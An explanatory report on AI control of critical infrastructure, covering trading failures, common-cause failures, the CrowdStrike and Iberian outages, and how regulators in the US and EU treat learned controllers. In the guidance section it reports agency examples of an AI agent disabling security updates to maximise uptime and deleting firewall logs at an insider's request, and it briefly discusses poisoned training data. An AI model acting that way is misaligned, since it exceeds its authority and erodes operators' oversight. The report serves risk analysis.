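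The result depends heavily on how the researchers represented AI. Nothing in the model learns. An "AI" player just has a longer list of options and sometimes picks a bad one at random. A real controller might make fewer bad choices, and real people might make more than the model allows. Tapia and colleagues caution that they tested only one algorithm and couldn't fully reproduce the earlier study they built on. The model also has no lines that overload, so it can't show a cascade of failures. The result gives some reason to limit how much any one player can change at once. The researchers also recommend human oversight, but they didn't simulate it.

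### Two trading failures

Fast programs have caused trouble in financial markets without using modern AI. On 6 May 2010, at 2.32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, according to *The Flash Crash*, a paper in the *Journal of Finance*. Mother Jones (2010) identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

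That rule works if high volume means plenty of buyers, but high-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, had begun passing the same contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in one 14-second period these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Their trades made up about 49 per cent of the total, so about 55,000 contracts changed hands. At 9 per cent of that volume, the selling program would add about 5,000 contracts to the market, even though hardly any new buyers had arrived.

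The disturbance spread from futures to individual shares. Staff of the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, found over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from what they had been moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

At 2.45 and 28 seconds, the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading for five seconds. The index future reopened at 1,056.75 and rose to 1,097 within three minutes, according to Duffy (2010), who testified to the US Senate for the exchange's owner, CME. The main share indices finished the day about 3 per cent down. Some accounts attribute more of the crash to deliberate manipulation, but the recovery after the pause is good evidence that briefly stopping fast programs can help.

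The failure at the trading firm Knight Capital began within the company. In 2005 its programmers moved some code in the software that sends orders to the market. This broke an old function that the firm no longer used but had not removed, so the function could no longer recognise when it had filled an order. In July 2012 staff installed new code incorrectly, and certain orders triggered the broken function.

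When the market opened on 1 August, the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC (2013). Knight traded 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them.

Knight Capital had no check that compared the orders leaving its trading software with the orders coming in. Each outgoing order may have looked normal even though the total was far too large. An AI that controls thousands of pumps or batteries needs a similar check on its combined output.

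### Failures with a shared cause

Engineers often install two controllers so that one can take over if the other fails. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together only once in a million demands. But some failures have a cause that affects both, such as a design mistake, a power cut or a technician who sets both up wrongly. Engineers call these common-cause failures. If *p* is the chance that one controller fails and β is the share of its failures that have a common cause, the chance that both fail is about

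β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

With β at 5 per cent, the chance that a common cause disables both controllers is about 1 in 20,000, roughly fifty times as high as one in a million. Adding a third controller barely helps if the common cause disables all three, because that 1 in 20,000 chance remains even though the chance of independent failures becomes tiny.

The real share may be higher than 5 per cent. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. It suggested values of β between 11 and 20 per cent for valves, detectors and measuring instruments, compared with the 5 to 7 per cent an industry handbook had used. At those values, two controllers would fail together 110 to 200 times as often as independent ones. The results varied widely between installations, and some had no common-cause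 failures for certain equipment. The study didn't cover controllers, so its figures are only a rough guide to them.

Copies of the same software can be much more likely to fail together. If a program gives the wrong command for a certain set of readings, a second copy with the same readings will normally give it too. For such faults β is close to 100 per cent, and the backup adds almost no protection. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) therefore emphasises finding what links redundant software components closely enough for them to fail together. Two copies of a learned controller, for example, might share training data, sensors and a supplier.

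The same reasoning applies to separate companies that use one AI model or cloud service. Suppose 1,000 waterworks each lose their AI controller one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, an average of one waterworks loses its controller each day, and more than five lose theirs on the same day only about once in five years. If all of them depend on one cloud service that fails one day in 1,000, they all lose their controllers together about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same, but when failures are independent, a utility in trouble can borrow staff and equipment from its neighbours.

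Sharing a supplier also has advantages. A large supplier can afford more testing than a small water company, and once it finds a fault, it can quickly correct it for every customer. But a bad update can reach them all just as quickly.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. More than 8.5 million of them crashed, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reported that television stations went off the air, flights were disrupted and hospitals cancelled appointments.

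A counting error caused the crashes. CrowdStrike's software compares activity on a computer with patterns that may indicate an attack. One type of pattern had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates accepted anything in the last field, so the software never needed the missing value. The July update required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of its data and crashed Windows.

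Several checks had missed the mistake for the same reason. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that the company's automated tests also accepted anything in the last field, and that the program that checked new updates assumed 21 values would be available. The number of checks was therefore a poor guide to how much protection they gave.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but that didn't undo the crashes. It took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of its customers' Windows installations to come back online. The company had not released the update in stages. If it had first sent the update to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

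CrowdStrike's product includes machine-learning models, but the company says the faulty file contained behavioural rules separate from them, so the outage was not an AI failure. But a vendor could distribute new versions of a learned controller in the same way, and customers might not know that their equipment's behaviour had changed. If the vendor supplied enough power companies, one bad version could cause a national shutdown like the one Gartner forecasts.

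### The Iberian blackout

At 12.33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout for over 20 years. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The blackout began with too much voltage, whereas most large blackouts involve too little power.

On the transmission grid, as on local lines, equipment can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Power stations can do this, and so can shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect when needed. A line tends to raise the voltage when it is lightly loaded and lower it when heavily loaded.

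That morning, operators in Spain and France had to stop oscillations, in which power surged back and forth across the grid. Their measures worked but also reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose. It was still below Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts, but that limit was higher than Portugal's 420 and close to the level at which generators disconnect.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the sequence that followed.

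| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Disconnecting protects a generator from high voltage. But the generators that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further for those that remained. Many of the disconnected generators' protective settings did not match the rules or what the grid needed. Small rooftop solar systems disconnected too.

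The separation from France came 24 seconds after the first of these losses. Operators had connected about 58 per cent of the shunt reactors' capacity, but they had to switch the reactors by hand and didn't have time to connect the rest. They had disconnected some of the reactors earlier because the oscillations had made the voltage too low, according to Power Magazine. The operators also couldn't see in real time how far generators were falling short of the reactive power the grid needed, pv magazine reported.

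Automatic protection also failed to save the grid. Relays disconnected customers as the frequency fell, which is the right response to a power shortage. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power, so it couldn't correct the high voltage.

ENTSO-E's briefing describes failures of settings, rules and coordination, and does not name AI among the causes. Many solar and wind farms kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they didn't respond to the voltage. Some conventional power stations also provided less voltage control than the rules required.

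The blackout can support arguments both for and against more automation. Automatic switching of the reactors might have helped, and people were too slow. But the panel says its proposed remedies use technology already available, so Spain doesn't have to wait for a learned controller. Such a controller might also have failed. If it had been trained in a simulator that covered only low-frequency emergencies, it would have learned to disconnect customers, as the relays did.

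### AI as another point of attack

An AI system usually needs more connections than the controller it replaces. A turbine's governor can work from the turbine's speed alone, but a controller in the cloud needs data from the plant and a way to send commands back. Anyone who takes over that connection could change the commands. A system that receives data but can't send anything back is safer in this respect, although people may still act on any false advice it gives.

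False readings can also lead a running model to a bad decision, and corrupted training data can build a fault into a model before a utility installs it. The utility may not be able to find such a fault by inspecting the model.

Failures can also spread through suppliers. A plant with an AI controller may depend on the companies that trained the model, host it and supplied its data. An attacker who breaks into one of these companies may reach many plants, just as CrowdStrike's mistake affected many customers.

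Failure calculations usually assume that failures happen by chance, so a low accident rate is weak evidence that a system is secure against attack. If a controller gives a dangerous command for one set of readings in a billion, those readings may not occur by chance for centuries. But an attacker who finds them can try to produce them on purpose, perhaps at several plants at once on the coldest night of the year.

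An attack doesn't require AI. Hackers cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 without it. AI can help utilities detect attacks, but a monitoring model can do that without permission to operate equipment, so this benefit is not a reason to give AI control.

### Whether AI has already caused an outage

None of the market failures and outages described above is a confirmed case of an AI controller cutting off an essential service. Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco comes closer, because cars driven by learned software blocked the streets. But a power cut triggered the stoppage, and many of the cars were waiting for people to respond.

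To confirm a case, investigators would have to show that a learned model's output reached the equipment and that customers would have kept their service if the output had been different. This would often be difficult because utilities don't have to publish which models they use, many plants keep poor records of what their controllers did, and large blackouts usually have several causes. A company might also accurately describe the event as a software fault without revealing whether the software used a learned model.

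AI controls so few systems capable of causing an outage that even a record of no outages would be weak evidence of its safety. If 100 learned controllers each ran for three years without causing an outage, the true rate could still be as high as one per 100 years of operation, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 10,000 controllers would cause about 100 outages a year. A single confirmed outage would not show that AI is less safe than conventional controllers, since they cause outages too.

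### Keeping failures from spreading

Separation keeps a fault in one system from reaching another. It can mean separate networks, sensors, power supplies or companies. When the lines between Spain and France disconnected, the rest of Europe's grid had no significant disturbance, but the lines could no longer carry power to support Spain. Cutting an AI controller off from the internet likewise protects it from outside attack but makes it harder to update.

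Diversity means using different equipment for the same job, so that one mistake is less likely to affect all of it. Two AI models from different companies may still have learned from the same data. A conventional controller with its own sensor is a better backup for an AI controller, because it doesn't depend on the same training data or sensor readings. A region could also buy its batteries from more than one vendor. But diversity costs more and gives a utility more suppliers to check.

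Rate limits restrict how much can change at once. In RAND's simulation, the ordinary players' small moves had this effect. In Spain, some generators without such limits changed their output so fast that the effect on voltage was comparable to switching equipment on or off. Grid operators can limit how fast a single plant changes its output and how fast all the plants one company controls change theirs. Adding a random delay of up to ten minutes to each of a million air conditioners would keep them from all switching on in the same second. But limits must still allow changes fast enough for emergencies, or they will block correct responses too.

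Software updates need a rate limit too. After its outage, CrowdStrike began releasing the kind of update that caused it in stages, with a waiting period after each, and gave customers more control over when they receive it. A learned controller may need a long wait, because a week of testing in cool weather won't reveal a fault that appears only in hot weather.

Circuit breakers stop a system when its behaviour becomes abnormal. Since the 2010 crash, American exchanges have had price bands that block trades in a share after a large, sudden move, and regulators have banned the placeholder quotes that let shares trade at a penny, according to the industry body SIFMA (2020). An equally simple breaker at Knight could have stopped the software after 100 outgoing orders for any one customer order. The firm would then have sent at most 21,200 orders, about half a per cent of the actual number. The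 threshold would need to be higher if the firm normally split large orders into more than 100 pieces.

A circuit breaker that shuts off a grid's AI has to hand control to something else, because a grid can't pause. Its design also has to account for many breakers tripping at once. Spain's generators were each set to disconnect when the voltage was too high, and they brought down the grid by disconnecting one after another. If thousands of batteries all shut off their AI control at the same threshold and went idle, the grid could lose their power just when it needed it. Engineers can stagger the thresholds or have the batteries keep running under a simple local rule, but they should test the whole group together before relying on either method.

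## What regulators require before AI may control

No general rule in the United States or the European Union stops an operator from handing control of infrastructure to AI. The main exceptions are nuclear plants and aircraft, whose regulators require evidence before a new control system goes into use. Other operators mostly have duties that apply whatever equipment they use, and a growing amount of nonbinding official advice about AI. The EU has passed binding requirements for some AI in infrastructure, but they don't apply until December 2027 and may not cover many learned controllers.

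### Advice that operators may ignore

Nine agencies in seven countries, including CISA, jointly published the most detailed official guidance in December 2025. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can produce plausible but false information.

The agencies are less strict about other AI. They advise operators to limit its active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warn that a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend that operators first consider whether an established technology could do the job. Operators should then test the AI on equipment built for testing, next on a realistic copy of the plant, and only then on the plant itself. The agencies also advise deciding in advance how poor the AI's performance must be for a non-AI system to take over.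 They recommend contracts that let the operator switch off AI features and require the vendor to report any sign that the AI could act inappropriately.

The agencies' worked example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets such as 25 per cent less downtime. The worst outcome they consider in that example is that a company replaces equipment too early. They don't suggest numbers for a controller.

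They also prefer that operators send data out of the control network to the AI, instead of giving the AI lasting access to that network. This works well for a model that predicts maintenance needs. But an operator who followed the advice strictly could use outside AI only as an adviser, because a controller has to send commands back into the network.

The agencies state that the guidance is voluntary. They also acknowledge that international AI standards are mostly written for office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

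On 1 May 2026, six agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand released separate guidance on language-model agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them unrestricted access to critical systems. The agencies warn that an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. In another example, an agent with broad permissions installs a security patch and also deletes the firewall logs, because a malicious insider asked for both in one message.

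The agencies want people, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval, and want approval before any high-impact action. An agent should stop and ask when uncertain, and it shouldn't be able to change its own permissions. Companies should widen its authority in stages and narrow it after failures. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but this is a weak check if the agents all run on the same model.

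The rule about low-risk tasks is hard to reconcile with the detailed advice on approving high-impact actions. The agencies presumably expect some companies to ignore the rule. They also write that AI agents are already increasingly operating across critical infrastructure, so at least some deployments preceded their advice.

NIST is planning guidance on AI in critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a future "profile" that would help operators specify what they need from AI developers, including predictable behaviour and safe failure. One example is AI that helps keep a system stable and comes with performance guarantees that others can verify. The note, dated 7 April 2026, only outlines the work and asks for contributions. In September, NIST also published a draft revision of its general *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), with comments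 due by 30 November. The main changes listed in the announcement don't mention AI.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act puts its main requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on what this means. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by an Irish law firm, a system has to meet three conditions:

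- its intended use concerns one of the listed kinds of infrastructure;
- it is a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure against physical harm or damage;
- a government has designated the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate EU law.

The second condition excludes AI that only improves performance, efficiency or cost. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include AI that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic and AI that monitors a grid's stability for anomalies. Its examples of systems that are not high-risk include demand forecasts, where other equipment handles safety, and traffic software that offers insights but doesn't directly change anything.

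The high-risk category therefore depends on whether the AI protects the infrastructure, not simply on how much authority it has. A model that only warns staff about grid instability could be high-risk, while a learned controller that moves equipment to save energy might not be. Google's cooling controller would probably fall outside the category in a European data centre, because its purpose is to save energy and separate controls enforce the limits. The learned controller at the Yokkaichi chemical plant would fall outside it because the list of infrastructure doesn't include chemical production.

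The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that a system can be classified as high-risk under the EU AI Act even if a person approves its output, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The Act does exempt some AI that does only minor work, such as sorting documents before a person makes a decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) let the provider judge whether its system qualifies, but a system that makes a specific recommendation can't count as merely preparing for a decision. McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to matter little for infrastructure, because AI that directly protects equipment does more than minor work.

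The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) interpret the AI Act but are not law. They acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, document how it works and build in automatic logs. The provider must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, stop it and stay alert to automation bias. The organisation using the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise it, monitor it and keep the logs for at least six months. For a large company, fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

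Under the EU AI Act, providers of AI for infrastructure generally check their own compliance, without an outside assessor. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but sets no maximum failure rate, so a provider could comply without showing that dangerous failures are rare. Telling supervisors about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much, may not help much either, given how often experienced radiologists accepted wrong suggestions.

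The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. For AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. For aircraft and trains, the EU instead has to write the AI requirements into the laws that already govern them.

A high-risk infrastructure system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the Act unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption gives vendors and operators a reason to install systems before December 2027. Many learned controllers need regular retraining. If retraining doesn't count as a significant change, a controller installed before the deadline might remain exempt for years.

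### Reliability standards in North America

Companies that run North America's high-voltage grid must meet binding standards whatever tools they use. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the US Department of Energy in 2024, reports over 1,800 registered companies and over 100 standards. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

One standard requires transmission operators to ensure that the state of their grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes. A company could use AI for the assessment, but if the AI failed and nobody noticed for an hour, the company would have broken the rule. Another standard requires automatic control because people would be too slow. Under it, power stations must keep their automatic voltage regulators on unless they have an exemption or the grid operator tells them otherwise.

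Transmission companies must also have certified staff in their control rooms, so they can't leave software to run them alone. But the certification rule doesn't specify how many decisions the staff must make themselves. NERC suggested in its comments that AI could let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. This might ease a shortage of skilled staff, but the operators relying on the AI's advice would be less able to recognise its mistakes.

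Most of these standards require a result, such as keeping voltage within limits, and leave the company to choose how to achieve it. The company doesn't have to prove in advance that a learned controller will succeed. NERC's cybersecurity standards come closer to requiring this, because companies generally have to test a software change before installing it at the most important control centres. But the test is meant to show that the change won't weaken security, so a controller could pass it and still make bad decisions.

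In its comments, NERC listed voltage and frequency control among the possible uses of AI, but did not approve them. It called the list preliminary and based it on public information, including a 2016 slide presentation and some AI-generated text.

The standards also don't cover local distribution networks, where AI is most likely to act without human approval.

### Where regulators want evidence first

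Nuclear regulators are much stricter. In Britain, a plant's owner needs a safety case before making a change that could affect safety. In the United States, an owner can make some changes without the regulator's approval, but not those that would more than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions. If nobody can estimate how often a learned controller will fail, the owner will struggle to show that the increase is minimal and will probably have to apply for approval.

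In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on AI. They recommended judging each use by the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the AI has. An AI that searches maintenance records needs far less evidence than one that helps control a reactor. The paper sets no new requirements, but the three regulators can already refuse a proposal whose evidence they find inadequate.

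Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design before it carries passengers, and they must also approve changes to the design. Retraining a neural network in the flight controls would be such a change, so a manufacturer couldn't release a new version every month. The technical standard that would help manufacturers justify using machine learning was still in preparation in 2026.

The rules for driverless taxis are different. American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but California also requires state permits. The state can suspend these permits, as it did with Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Permits let a regulator stop a whole fleet quickly, though they don't require proof of a very low failure rate.

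American water companies must meet legal limits on contaminants, and states often have to approve major changes to treatment plants. Neither rule is specific to AI. Adding requirements can be difficult. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems, then withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued.

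| Setting | What a learned controller needs before use |
|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | A safety case or the regulator's approval, unless the change is minor |
| Airliner | Approval of the design and of later changes |
| Driverless taxi in California | State permits |
| High-voltage grid in North America | No AI-specific approval; security tests at important control centres |
| High-risk infrastructure AI in the EU | The provider's own assessment, from December 2027 |
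| Drinking water in the US | No AI-specific approval; possible state review of changes to treatment |
| Local electricity network in the US | Usually no AI-specific approval |

### Whether existing duties are enough

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that companies are adopting AI faster than anyone is managing its risks. It compares this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and created security problems they still struggle with. It calls for safeguards now, because changing course will be harder once infrastructure depends on AI. The available surveys don't fully support the paper's claim that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid, since they found much more AI in planning and forecasting than in control.

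The opposing argument is that operators already have strong reasons to be careful. A utility that causes a blackout has broken its duties whether the mistake came from AI, a spreadsheet or an engineer. Rules written for one technology can also go out of date, or burden a harmless forecasting model just because it is called AI. And a company that ignored the voluntary guidance might have to explain why in court, since published advice can be evidence of what a careful operator would have done.

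How well liability works depends on the kind of harm. The Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing an estimated $30 billion in claims from wildfires that its equipment had helped cause. Utilities usually pay much less for blackouts, because their terms of service often limit what customers can claim. After the New York blackout of 1977, a man who had fallen on a dark staircase sued the power company. The state's highest court rejected his claim because the company's customer for the staircase lighting was his landlord.

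Suppose an AI controller would save a utility $1 million a year but add a 1 per cent annual chance of a blackout that costs the public $500 million. The expected harm is $5 million a year, so society would lose $4 million a year on balance. But if the utility had to pay only a tenth of the damage, its expected cost would be $500,000 a year, and it would still gain $500,000 a year by installing the controller.

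Liability also works only if someone can show what caused the harm, which is difficult if the utility kept no record of the controller's inputs. New EU product-liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, partly address this. They treat software, including AI, as a product, and let courts presume that a product is defective when technical complexity makes this too hard to prove. But they cover injuries and damage to private property, not a factory's lost production during a blackout.

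Existing duties are therefore a reasonable safeguard where the operator would pay for most of the harm and investigators could trace it. They are a weaker safeguard against rare, widespread blackouts. New York has ordered utilities to report their AI use, which will help regulators find out where such a risk exists, but the order doesn't require evidence that the AI is safe.

### One voltage controller under different rules

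Suppose an American utility wants a learned controller to set the voltage regulators and solar inverters on a local network. The controller should reduce wasted energy while keeping every home between 228 and 252 volts (240 volts plus or minus 5 per cent).

NERC's standards don't apply, because this is local distribution. The state regulator will usually enforce voltage limits, and it may question the cost when the utility next asks to raise its prices. In New York the utility would also have to report the controller. Apart from these requirements, the utility could switch the controller on in many states without showing anyone a test result.

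If the utility followed the December 2025 guidance, it would first check whether conventional optimisation could save as much energy. It would then test the controller on a copy of the network under conditions such as failed sensors and sudden cloud cover. To avoid giving an outside system broad access, it could run the controller on its own computers and have the field devices accept only settings within a fixed range.

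The utility would also need a threshold for switching the AI off and returning to the devices' local rules. Suppose 10,000 smart meters each report every 15 minutes, which makes 960,000 readings a day. If one reading in 100,000 is wrong and falls outside the limits, a rule that reacted to a single bad reading would switch the AI off about ten times a day. The utility could instead wait for several neighbouring meters to agree, as long as they do so before the voltage damages anything.

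On the high-voltage grid, the same kind of controller would come under NERC's standards. The company would need certified staff on duty, would have to follow the cybersecurity rules for its equipment, and could be fined if the voltage went outside its limits. It still wouldn't need NERC to approve the AI.

In the EU, whether the product counted as high-risk would depend partly on how the vendor described it. It would probably not be high-risk if its stated purpose was to reduce wasted energy and separate equipment protected the network. It probably would be if its stated purpose was to prevent dangerous voltages and the government had designated the utility as a critical entity. The vendor might not know about the designation because, according to McCann FitzGerald, operators don't have to disclose it. They can instead ask for a compliant product in the purchase contract.

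A learned voltage controller for a nuclear plant's emergency generators would need far more evidence. Those generators power the cooling pumps when the grid fails, so the owner would have to convince the nuclear regulator that the controller would work in an emergency the plant might never have had. A conventional voltage regulator already does this job and has decades of records, so the owner would have little reason to seek approval for a learned one.
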